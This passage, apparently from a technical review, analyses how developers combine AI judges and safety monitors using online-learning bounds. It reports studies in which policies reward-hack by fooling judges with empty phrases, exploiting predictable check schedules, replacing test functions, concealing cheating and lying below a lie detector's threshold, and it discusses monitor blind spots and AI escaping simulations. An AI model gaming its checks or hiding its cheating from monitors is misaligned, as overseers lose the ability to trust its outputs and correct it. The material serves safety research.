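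When Rentschler and Roberts trained the self-judging policy for much longer, its accuracy also fell sharply, while the reward kept rising. Its solutions repeated the final answer many times or included empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". One problem asks how much more food a customer must order to reach an $18 minimum when the order so far comes to $15. The correct answer is $3, but the policy gave 12 before doing any working, wrote that the order came to $18, and then calculated 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever the survey says.

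They then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral NeMo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as before. The policy had again learned to write wrong solutions that most of the judges approved.

Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious way to combine judges. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average probability is 0.75, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. A high reward therefore requires nearly all the judges to approve. The policy also has a strong incentive to raise the lowest probability, because going from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the reward as much as going from 0.5 to 1. The collapse suggests the policy found errors the judges shared, even though the four models came from different developers.

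### True answers for 1% of the problems

In further runs, the judge, but not the policy, saw the true answer to some of the problems before it replied. With true answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Each update used 96 problems, so at 1% about one problem per update came with a true answer.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the true answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The true answers may also make deception lower the policy's average reward. Suppose a judge without the true answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for an honest, correct solution and 0.99 for a wrong one that uses a trick, so the trick gains 0.095 in reward. Suppose also that a judge with the true answer gives the honest solution a probability close to 1 and the wrong one 0.001, so the trick loses 6.9. If the policy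 uses the trick on every problem, the gains and losses balance when 1.4% of the problems come with true answers. At 10%, the losses are about eight times the gains, while at 1% the trick still raises the average reward slightly.

These probabilities are invented, but they show why the logarithm matters. If the reward were the probability itself, the trick would gain 0.09 when it worked and lose about 1 when it failed, so the developer would need true answers for more than 8% of the problems to make the trick lower the average reward.

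The experiment covers one small policy and one kind of problem. The slight decline at 1% could also be the start of a slower collapse, which only longer training would reveal.

A few true answers do not always help this much. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 1,000 questions with true answers and 3,000 without. The reward for the unlabelled questions depended on the model's own confidence. Adding the unlabelled questions raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points over training on the labelled ones alone.

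The paper's method tracks how the policy's success rate on each question changes during training. For an unlabelled question, "success" means agreeing with the policy's most common answer. The method then trains only on the unlabelled questions whose success rates change in a similar way to those of the labelled ones. This raised accuracy to 42.6%, 3.2 points above training on the labelled questions alone and 4.3 points above the best method that used 45,000 questions and no labels. However, the success rate could change in much the same way when the policy gradually settles on a wrong answer as when it learns to solve the question.

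### Hedge with occasional checks

Hedge can also work with true answers for only some outputs. In *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) study a learner that can check the true answer in only m of T rounds. In the 2004 conference version, which has the same title, they credit the problem to Helmbold and Panizza.

The learner has a trusted source check each output independently with probability ε = m/T. After a check, the learner multiplies each judge's weight by exp(−ηℓ/ε), where ℓ is that judge's loss. Without a check, the weights stay the same. Dividing by ε compensates for the missing checks, because a loss of ℓ counts as ℓ/ε with probability ε and as 0 otherwise, which averages to ℓ.

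The proof in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* again tracks the logarithm of the total weight. The bound from below is the same as for Hedge, with counted losses in place of true ones. The bound from above uses the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. A counted loss never exceeds 1/ε, so its square is at most 1/ε times the loss itself. In each round, the logarithm of the total weight therefore changes by at most

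−η × (average counted loss) × (1 − η/(2ε)),

where the average uses the judges' current weights. Summing over the rounds, comparing the two bounds and taking expectations gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/(2ε).

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(2ε ln N / T), where it equals T√(2 ln N / m). The table gives this bound for four judges and 10,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs checked | Number of checks | Bound on total regret | Bound per output |
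|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,665 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 527 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 167 | 0.02 |

The last row is twice the earlier bound of 83 because this proof uses a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's.

The bound per output, √(2 ln N / m), depends on the number of checks, m, but not on the number of outputs. A thousand random checks give a bound of 0.05 per output whether the policy writes ten thousand outputs or ten million. A bound of 0.01 takes about 27,700 checks. No method can improve on the 1/√m rate in general, because with two judges and m checks the worst-case regret is at least 0.14/√m per output. If one judge makes no errors, the regret per output falls much faster, roughly in proportion to 1/m.

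These figures are averages over the coin tosses, and a single run can do much worse. At 99% confidence, the book's corresponding bound is 0.59 per output with 1,000 checks. With 100 checks it exceeds 1, so it is useless. Lowering the bound to 0.1 at the same confidence takes about 34,800 checks.

A learner can use fewer checks by choosing which answers to check. The forecaster in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) collects labels mainly when the weighted experts disagree. In a simulation with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, it needed far fewer labels than one per round, and its regret was only slightly higher than with every label. This method suits reweighting, which depends only on differences between the judges' losses. But it is poor at finding shared errors, because it would rarely check the wrong solutions that fooled most of Rentschler and Roberts's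 panel.

### Why the checks must be unpredictable

The proof lets the environment react to every past check but requires the environment to settle the current outcome before the coin toss. Suppose instead that the developer checks every hundredth output and that the policy's behaviour comes to depend on this schedule. D is right on every output, while A, B and C are right only on the checked ones. All four judges do equally well on the checks, so their weights stay equal. The aggregate loses 0.75 on each of the 9,900 unchecked outputs, or 7,425 in total, while D loses nothing.

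Checking one randomly chosen output from each block of 100 isn't enough either, because the rest of the block is safe to exploit once the check has happened. *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning* (Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method can have a regret of T/4. In the paper's example, the candidate predictors agree until the check and disagree afterwards. On average, half of each block remains after the check, and the learner is wrong on half of that remainder because it has no information about which predictor is right.

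Their solution is to start a new window after each check and choose the time of the next check at random within it. If the window has length Δ and the next check comes after a time u, the learner multiplies the checked loss by 1 − u/Δ, the probability that it would still be waiting for a check at that point. Late checks need this correction because an earlier check would often have ended the window before then. Tossing a separate coin to decide whether to check each output is simpler and avoids the problem, because the tosses are independent.

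Training can produce this behaviour without any intention on the policy's part, because it reinforces tricks wherever they go unchecked. If a developer checks only mathematics answers, because a program can check them easily, the policy may learn to answer mathematics accurately but exploit the judges in essays. Checks therefore have to cover every kind of output. A developer who reuses prompts should also check different ones on each pass, so that the policy cannot learn which prompts go unchecked.

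The true answers must also stay out of the policy's prompt. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the policy's prompt during training and replaced it with a random answer at test time. Policies trained for correctness, whether with true answers or a judge, learned to justify whatever answer the prompt contained.

### Correcting the reward or reweighting the judges

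Label-efficient prediction uses true answers to change the judges' weights. Rentschler and Roberts kept the weights fixed and instead used the true answer to change the reward for that problem. Reweighting doesn't help against a trick that fools all four judges equally. Putting a true answer in the reward does help, because it makes the policy less likely to use the trick on later problems, including those without true answers. No regret bound measures this benefit, because regret compares judges only on the outputs the policy wrote.

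Reweighting works better when only one judge fails. Suppose the policy exploits judge A on every output while the other three have a loss of 0.05. With 1% of outputs checked, A's share of the weight falls from 25% to about 1.4% after 20 checks, or roughly 2,000 outputs. A then has little influence on the reward for any output, checked or not. A developer could use the same check for both purposes, and the regret bound would still hold because it applies even when the policy reacts to past checks.

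*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case between the two, such as a platform that sends some posts to human reviewers before deciding whether to flag them. The learner can make k queries, each of which reveals the best option in the current round, and it gets no other feedback. On those k rounds it can do better than the best fixed option, which partly offsets its regret in other rounds. For four judges, 10,000 outputs and 1,000 queries, the regret bound is 277, compared with 527 when the checks come after the decision. But the result assumes that the environment fixes all the losses in advance, which is not true of a policy in training.

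### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also use new labels to retrain the judge. In each of four rounds, Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label preferences between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million, and the policy was restarted each round. In the first round, quality dropped below its starting level of about zero once the KL divergence passed roughly 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at large divergences.

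Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or an equally large sample from every round. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The gold model also supplied the quality scores, so the experiment, like that of Coste and colleagues, did not measure the gold model's own faults.

Wolf and colleagues also averaged the scores of the reward models from every round, which worked no better than using the latest model alone. This may be because the older models still had the flaws that earlier policies had exploited, and equal weights kept those flaws in the reward. With reward models of 160 million parameters, both the mean and the lowest score had come close by the fourth round to the results of pooling the data.

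New training data did not help in a larger experiment on clinical counselling. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy against a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The policy's score from the reward model kept rising, while its results on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

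They then retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 new ones, which contrasted good replies with replies that showed known faults. A new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly in different ways. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. However, the new pairs did not come from psychologists. The old reward model had helped to pick the good replies, and a language model had identified the faults, so the result is weak evidence about what fresh human labels would do.

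Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's replies and could propose one new penalty for a behaviour that the reward model seemed to overrate. A smaller model then checked every reply for the penalised behaviours. Late in training, the average benchmark score was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 with the reward model alone. The creative writing scores were 60.8 and 56.0, respectively. The penalties address flaws soon after they appear, but only if the language model recognises them.

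A corrected reward may also stop working if training runs much longer than the repair did. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired reward functions performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and glucose monitoring. In glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair.

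*Cooper* (2025) avoids this mismatch by updating the reward model throughout the policy's training, and reports less exploitation and better results. It relies on simple rules that are very reliable when they mark an answer as correct. Such rules exist for many mathematics problems but not for counselling replies, where a developer would have to pay people to label replies throughout training.

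## Safety monitors: unseen misses and monitors used as rewards

A developer can correct a judge only after discovering its mistakes, and a safety monitor's worst mistakes usually go undiscovered. A monitor returns either a flag or a suspicion score that counts as a flag above some threshold. Nearly everything it reads is harmless. Reviewers investigate the flagged cases and let the rest through, so they learn about false flags but rarely about misses. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a monitor of AI agents, describes a flag as a reason for review, not proof that the agent did anything wrong. It also warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

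Rare harm causes problems even when a trusted source checks every output. Suppose 100 outputs in 100,000 are harmful, and a monitor misses 10% of harmful outputs and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 90 harmful outputs, misses 10 and flags 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If every error counts equally, its total loss is 1,009, while a monitor that never flags anything has a loss of 100. Hedge would therefore move almost all the weight to the monitor that never flags.

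The developer can prevent this by giving a miss a loss of 1 and a false flag a loss of 0.01, which brings the total losses to 20 and 100. The general regret bound for four monitors is then 263, which is too large to be useful. But if the developer knows beforehand that some monitor's total loss will be at most 20, Freund and Schapire's bound for small losses gives a regret of at most about 9.

### Flagging when any monitor flags

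Since a miss usually does more harm than a false flag, developers may choose to flag an output whenever any monitor does. If three monitors have the error rates above and their errors are independent, all three miss a harmful output 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, and at least one flags a harmless output 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% of the time.

If 5% of harmful outputs fool all three monitors, the panel misses at least 5%, fifty times the rate it would have if the monitors' errors were independent, even though each monitor alone misses only 10%. A fourth monitor with the same blind spot would hardly reduce the misses, but would raise false flags to 3.9%. The table assumes that errors outside the blind spot are independent.

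| Rule | Missed, no shared blind spot | Missed, 5% fool all three | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Any of three flags | 0.1% | 5.0% | 2.97% |
| At least two of three flag | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% |

With the blind spot, requiring two flags instead of one misses only slightly more harm and cuts the false flags in 100,000 outputs from about 2,970 to 30. A developer who wrongly assumed that the monitors' misses were independent would require only one flag, and reviewers would spend much more time on false flags for little extra safety. The reduction in false flags is smaller if the monitors also tend to raise them on the same outputs.

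Monitors that work in different ways can still catch the same cases. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* (2026) tested a nearly perfect probe for reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task. The probe added almost nothing to direct checks of the output, because the hacks that emerged in training were mostly obvious.

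### Apple tasting

*Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) studies a learner that must taste or discard each apple in a series and gets feedback only when it tastes. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out about the second kind. For a monitor, tasting corresponds to flagging an output for review, and discarding a good apple to letting a harmful output through.

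If one of four monitors never errs, a learner can catch every bad output with at most three false flags. It flags an output whenever any remaining monitor does, and removes every monitor that a review proves wrong. The perfect monitor is never removed, so the learner misses nothing, and each false flag removes at least one of the other three.

This method can produce far too many false flags when the learner has a very large set of possible rules instead of four monitors. Helmbold and colleagues' alternative starts from a learner that, with full feedback, would make at most M₊ false flags and M₋ misses. The new learner also inspects each unflagged output with probability p, and learns from a miss only when an inspection finds it. Three terms bound its expected mistakes:

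- It makes at most M₊ false flags of the original kind.
- It inspects at most pT outputs that it would otherwise have let through.
- Each of the M₋ misses must occur 1/p times on average before an inspection finds it, which adds M₋/p.

The total is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where it equals M₊ + 2√(TM₋). With M₋ = 4 and T = 10,000 outputs, the learner inspects 2% of unflagged outputs. The inspections and the misses then add at most 200 mistakes each.

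In a later paper with the same main title, *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) prove that when some rule is always right, the worst-case number of mistakes can stay constant, grow like √T or grow like T, depending on the set of rules. With full feedback, it can only stay constant or grow like T. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it judges the cases, which makes a fourth growth rate possible, at most logarithmic. When no rule is perfect, regret still grows at least like √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

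### Weights updated only on flagged cases

All real monitors make mistakes, so a developer needs weights instead of strict elimination. Suppose four monitors, A, B, C and D, start with equal weights and judge 100,000 outputs. Of these, 2,000 are harmful in a way that only D detects, and all four are right about the rest. The panel flags an output when monitors with at least half the total weight flag it, and the developer updates the weights only after a review.

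D's flags never lead to a review, because D has only a quarter of the weight. The reviewed cases give all four monitors the same loss, so the weights never change. The panel misses 2,000 harmful outputs, but the review records would contain no panel errors. D misses no harmful outputs, so regret is 2,000, and it grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

Raman and colleagues restore a regret bound by guaranteeing every output some chance of review. If the monitors that flag an output hold a share s of the weight, their algorithm flags it with probability

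p = (1 − η)s + η.

After a review, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each monitor that was wrong by a factor of exp(−η/p), where p is the probability that the case was reviewed. Dividing by p makes up for similar cases that went unreviewed, as in label-efficient prediction. With N monitors, T cases and η = √(ln N / (2T)), expected regret is at most 3√(T ln N).

In the example, η is about 0.0026 and the bound is 1,117. The algorithm would actually miss about 520 harmful outputs and inspect about 260 harmless ones. Most of the misses come early, before D has gained much weight.

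*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) proves that if some rule is always right, a deterministic learner can succeed whenever a randomised one can. But when no monitor is always right and the policy can adapt to a fixed inspection schedule, unpredictable inspections are still safer.

The bound is much less useful when harm is rare. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a panel that flags nothing averages only 0.001 errors per output. With four monitors, the bound guarantees regret per output below that level only after about 12.5 million outputs. Misses are also hard to find by inspection. If the panel misses 5% of harmful outputs, a reviewer would have to inspect about 19,000 unflagged outputs, on average, to find one miss.

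Even then, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether a wrong answer was a deception or an honest mistake because, as *Misalignment classifiers* points out, the difference depends on the agent as well as the output. A developer could instead define the checked outcome by what the agent did, such as deleting a file without permission. That is easier to verify, but it leaves out the agent's intentions.

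### Penalties for detected cheating

A monitor that only alerts reviewers puts no training pressure on the policy. If the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for each flag, training favours any change that leads to fewer flags, whether or not the policy behaves better.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models this choice. A policy receives a reward of 1 for success, and the developer withholds it when the monitor detects cheating. Suppose honest work reduces the policy's net reward by 0.3, cheating reduces it by 0.05 and concealing the cheating reduces it by another 0.05. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating. The average net reward is then 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 for open cheating and 0.5 for concealed cheating. For honest work, it is 0.7 times the chance that the task is solvable.

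The penalty therefore restores honest work on tasks that the policy has learned to treat as at least 71% likely to be solvable. On impossible tasks, giving up beats concealed cheating only if the monitor detects more than 90% of the concealed cheating. Hochberg also considers repairing the test so that cheating earns no reward, which removes the incentive to conceal it. Rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible can also work, if someone checks enough of them. According to Hochberg, OpenAI does not change the training rewards of samples that its misalignment monitors flag, to avoid selecting for concealment.

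### Lie detectors in preference labelling

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested both outcomes. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful reply and a reply that contradicted the facts. They trained a lie detector on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's activations for 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. These values represent cheap labellers who prefer a lie unless the detector alerts them.

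They trained policies on the resulting preferences using either GRPO or direct preference optimisation. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, so the policy tries out its own replies. Direct preference optimisation learns from the fixed pairs, so the policy has much less opportunity to discover new kinds of reply.

With GRPO, how often the policy lied depended heavily on the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches. The policy lied in 8% of its replies in one run with 95% sensitivity, and in 93% of them in another run with 57% sensitivity. When sensitivity was below about 70%, policies lied in the great majority of replies. With direct preference optimisation, they lied in under 25% of replies at realistic sensitivities.

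The threshold calculated from the rewards alone is much lower. If a detector catches a fraction d of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, on average. This is less than the reward for the truth when d exceeds one third. But d is an average over the lies in the dataset, and GRPO can favour the lies that the detector misses. A sensitivity measured before training therefore overstates the detector's protection.

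The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. At about 70% sensitivity, a strong penalty brought the deception rate close to zero, while weak penalties led to about 90% undetected lies. At about 90% sensitivity, it made much less difference. The penalty favoured honesty because it kept the models close to starting models that were already fairly honest, so a dishonest starting model would not offer this protection.

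The dishonest policy trained at 57% sensitivity told lies that scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above honest replies. A lower threshold would have caught those lies, but it would also have falsely flagged more honest replies. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors with over 90% sensitivity, strong KL penalties, training methods with little exploration, and separate monitors that aren't used for labelling.

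### Random errors and learnable errors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) separate a monitor's accuracy from the pattern of its errors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on programming problems where it could replace the function that tested its code, and penalised it when a monitor flagged it for doing so. Some monitors were probes or language models. Others started from the true answer and reversed it at random, so their errors had no pattern for the policy to learn.

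Across ten runs per setting, monitors that erred at random, with 70% or 90% accuracy, matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. With random errors at 90% accuracy, cheating earned an average of 0.8 however the policy cheated, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. For a panel, the monitors' average error rate therefore matters less than whether the policy can find outputs on which they reliably err.

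An earlier study by the same group, *Steering RL training* (2025), found a more encouraging result for probes. Without a monitor, the policy cheated on 79% of test problems. A probe penalty reduced this to 0%, while a monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors reduced it to 15%. The study used only three runs per setting, and the 15% came from a single run in which the policy learned to cheat.

The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference. The 2025 probe learned from examples of the same kind of cheating, while the standard 2026 probe learned from other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from the programming environment, it also suppressed the cheating. But a developer can build such a probe only after seeing the cheating.

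### Probes as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as rewards to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to retract or correct its own false claims. Two probes found claims likely to be false, and two others scored the model's retractions and corrections. All four had learned from labels by a larger model, which used web search to check facts.

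During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. The policy therefore could not raise its reward by changing its own activations, though it could still write text that misled the probes, as with any reward model.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 35 points came from the model writing more carefully after corrections were inserted partway through its answer, 13 from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from a change in the policy's ordinary writing. With monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims, so much of the benefit came from using the probes as monitors.

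The reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the frozen model or the trained policy, so training had not made their ranking worse. The monitoring probes, which never supplied a reward, found 61% of false claims in the trained policy's text without inserted corrections, and 88% of their flags were correct. The number of claims per answer hardly changed, so the policy had not simply become vaguer. But the larger model that supplied the training labels also graded the results, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the outcome.

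Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested probes kept out of training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, using either probes or a text classifier to choose the less toxic reply in each pair. The last two columns give the probability that a probe ranks a toxic reply above a harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

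| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies after training | Held-out probes | Probes retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity started at 23%. Training on probes reduced it less than training on the classifier did, but left it easier to detect. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining makes large sets of probes mostly unnecessary. In their classifier result, however, retrained probes did worse than held-out ones. They ran each condition only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

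These experiments support training on monitors only under fairly narrow conditions. The monitor's signal mostly remained useful when the policy learned from fixed pairs, when a sensitive detector caught nearly all lies, or when the reward came from a frozen model and honest improvement was easy to learn. None of the experiments tested a frontier model.

### Holding some monitors back

The case for training on monitors is that a monitor can supply information that human labels lack. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that using their labelling model instead would have cost $344,000. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026) argues that training on monitors could plausibly be very helpful for safety, and that refusing to study it would be a mistake. The post leaves open whether training frontier models this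 way would do more good than harm.

The argument for holding monitors back from training is that using a monitor to select a policy differs from using it to change the policy. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, meaning models with goals the developer did not intend. A test is right about 90% of the time. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore 50% likely to be aligned, up from 10%. If the developer trains models to pass the test, misaligned models may pass much more often, which would make a pass weaker evidence of alignment.

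A weak test adds little evidence even when the developer holds it back. The same post considers the objection that only 1% of models might be aligned, and these might be only twice as likely as the others to pass. A pass would then raise the chance of alignment to about 2%.

A held-back monitor also needs different blind spots from the monitor used in the reward. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs, where 5% of harmful outputs always fool both and the monitors' misses on the rest are independent. If training removes only the harmful outputs that the first monitor detects, the second monitor's catch rate falls from 90% to about 47%. Hochberg suggests comparing how often the two monitors flag the policy. If the second monitor detects more concealed cheating and the two are otherwise equally accurate, a gap between their flag rates is evidence of concealment. Equal rates are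 little evidence against concealment, because both monitors may be missing the same cases.

Some monitors can be used for training while others are held in reserve. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025) argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) accepts training on one monitor if other reliable ones remain, and argues that the real danger is training on all of them.

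Hedge gives every judge on the panel some weight, so it keeps no monitor in reserve. A monitor gains weight when it catches harm that the others miss, which puts the policy under more pressure to satisfy it. A developer who wants reserve monitors therefore has to leave them off the panel, and the regret bound then does not compare Hedge with them, even if one is the most accurate monitor available.

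## Mistakes that cannot be undone

For any panel of monitors, a regret bound limits only the total excess error across all outputs. With four monitors and 10,000 outputs, Hedge can make up to 83 more errors than the best monitor, and the bound still holds if each of these errors lets an agent delete a hospital's records. Correct verdicts on later outputs offset the errors in the total, but they don't restore the records.

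Counting each failure as 1,000 ordinary errors doesn't help, because the bound then grows a thousandfold, to about 83,000. That still allows 83 failures, and it no longer limits ordinary errors, since 10,000 outputs can contain at most 10,000 of them.

The bound on total failures grows with the length of the run, from 83 in 10,000 outputs to 833 in a million, and it passes one at the second output. Even if one of the four judges never fails, Freund and Schapire's bound for small losses still allows ln 4, or about 1.4 failures, because Hedge moves weight away from the other judges only after they fail. To avoid even the first failure, a learner needs a safe action to take while it is still unsure, such as running a harmless test or asking someone.

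### Testing before deployment

In *Online Learning 2*, an early Alignment Forum post based on an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, a learner tests several experts and then permanently deploys one. The experts' catastrophic choices do no harm during the test phase because they happen in a simulation or only on paper. An expert's payoff is its reward minus a penalty equal to its chance of catastrophe divided by τ, a very small number that represents how much risk the developer tolerates.

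Standard bandit algorithms need far too many trials here, because payoffs can be as low as −1/τ and catastrophes are rare among ordinary inputs. The post proposes testing each expert on inputs where a catastrophe seems likely. The learner has a guess about where each expert fails, and the guess must contain "a grain of truth", meaning that for some known number a, it gives every input at least 1/a of the probability that the input has among the expert's actual catastrophes.

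Suppose an expert causes a catastrophe on one ordinary input in a million, and a = 100. Then at least 1% of inputs drawn from the guess trigger a catastrophe, so 459 clean tests on such inputs are enough to rule out the expert with 99% confidence. Testing on ordinary inputs would require about 4.6 million clean tests.

The post acknowledges that this approach relies on strong assumptions. A guess with a grain of truth for every expert and every input may be very hard to find. The learner must also know which inputs it will receive after deployment, and at least one expert must carry no risk. The separation between testing and deployment fails if the AI system can escape its simulation.

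A follow-up removed the separate phases and let an adversary choose the inputs. In each round, the learner randomly either tests its choice or acts on it, and is more likely to test when it estimates a higher risk. Regret and the number of tests both grow like T^(5/6), however small τ is. The learner now needs risk estimates that are never too low and, in total, not much too high, which would probably take a lot of labelled data. It also still needs a risk-free option, which for many systems is to do nothing, but doing nothing is not safe for a self-driving car in traffic.

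### Whether an online guarantee covers deployment

Christiano's research agenda, iterated amplification, trains each model under the supervision of a system built from many copies of the previous model. He expects the training to satisfy something like a regret bound, so that over a long sequence of tasks the model does nearly as well on average as the best model it could have learned to be. In an online discussion, commenters pressed him on how much such a bound helps when a single failure can be fatal.

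One commenter suggested that a model that had made all the errors its regret bound allows during training should make few afterwards, even if the inputs changed, because the bound assumes nothing about the inputs. Christiano replied that nobody could train a model to that point, because doing so would require knowing the exact bound and finding every mistake the model might make. A deployed model could therefore do arbitrarily badly until corrective data arrived, which after a catastrophe would generally be too late.

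The commenter objected that if regret at the end of training is 1,000 below the bound, the model can get its next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the guarantee. Those errors might come at any time, perhaps when AI systems act much faster than people can correct them.

Christiano agreed, but he wants to apply the guarantee to a model that searches for inputs on which another model would behave dangerously. If the testing model fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are wasted, which is very different from the tested model failing on 10% of its inputs. The developer can freeze a model that seems safe and keep testing it. Even if the bound allows 1,000 bad tests in a row, 1,001 tests are still a tiny part of a training run.

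A missed flaw does no damage during a test, so this reply works, but only if there is a comparator that can find the flaw. If no model that training could produce would notice it, 1,001 clean results are compatible with zero regret, just as a panel can have zero regret while all its members overrate lists. Christiano accepts this dependence and thinks the approach would fail anyway without a capable tester.

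Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes one way to train such a tester. An adversary searches for catastrophic behaviour by the agent. When it succeeds, the example goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with +1. A failed attempt earns the adversary −1. Christiano writes that the method has serious problems and that he doesn't expect it to work on its own.

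Another commenter doubted that a developer can treat catastrophes separately. An AI system given a task as large as preventing nuclear war makes many small decisions, which could go wrong together because they come from the same faulty model. Christiano answered that he was trying to rule out a narrower class of alignment failures, not every way of performing badly. The objection is strongest where harm builds up over many steps, because no single decision looks like a catastrophe to the tester.

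### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) replaces the sum of losses with a product of payoffs. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the probability of getting through the whole run without one. A 0.1% risk per round is small as an average loss, but over 10,000 rounds it leaves a 0.005% chance of survival.

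In each round the agent sees an input and either acts on its own or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. It never observes the payoffs, since in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. The goal is for total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the run gets longer, while the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

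The agent also needs to be able to learn from similar cases. If μ(x, y) is the payoff of action y on input x and m(x) is the mentor's action, the paper assumes that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Copying what the mentor did on a nearby input is then almost as safe as asking again.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has, in general, a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The proof draws inputs uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 and cuts the interval into f equal sections. The correct action in one section gives no information about the correct action in any other. The wrong action adds no risk at a section's edges and adds a risk of L/(2f) at its midpoint.

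Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, with 10,000 sections and L = 1. No wrong action carries a risk above 0.005%. But the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there, so it acts wrongly on about 45% of inputs. These small risks add up, and its chance of survival is about 0.001%.

The positive result needs the mentor's rule to come from a known class of limited complexity. In the construction above, the complexity grows with the length of the run, because every section adds another independent choice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give two sufficient conditions:

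- The class has finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every combination of answers. The inputs must also be *smooth*, meaning that no region gets more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution.
- The class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some rule in the class is always right. The inputs can then be arbitrary.

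The algorithm runs Hedge on a finite set of rules that approximates the class, and updates the weights from questions the agent asks the mentor at random. Before acting on Hedge's choice, the agent finds the nearest earlier input on which the mentor took the same action. If that input is more than a distance r away, the agent asks the mentor. Hedge keeps the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check keeps the extra risk of each one below L × r.

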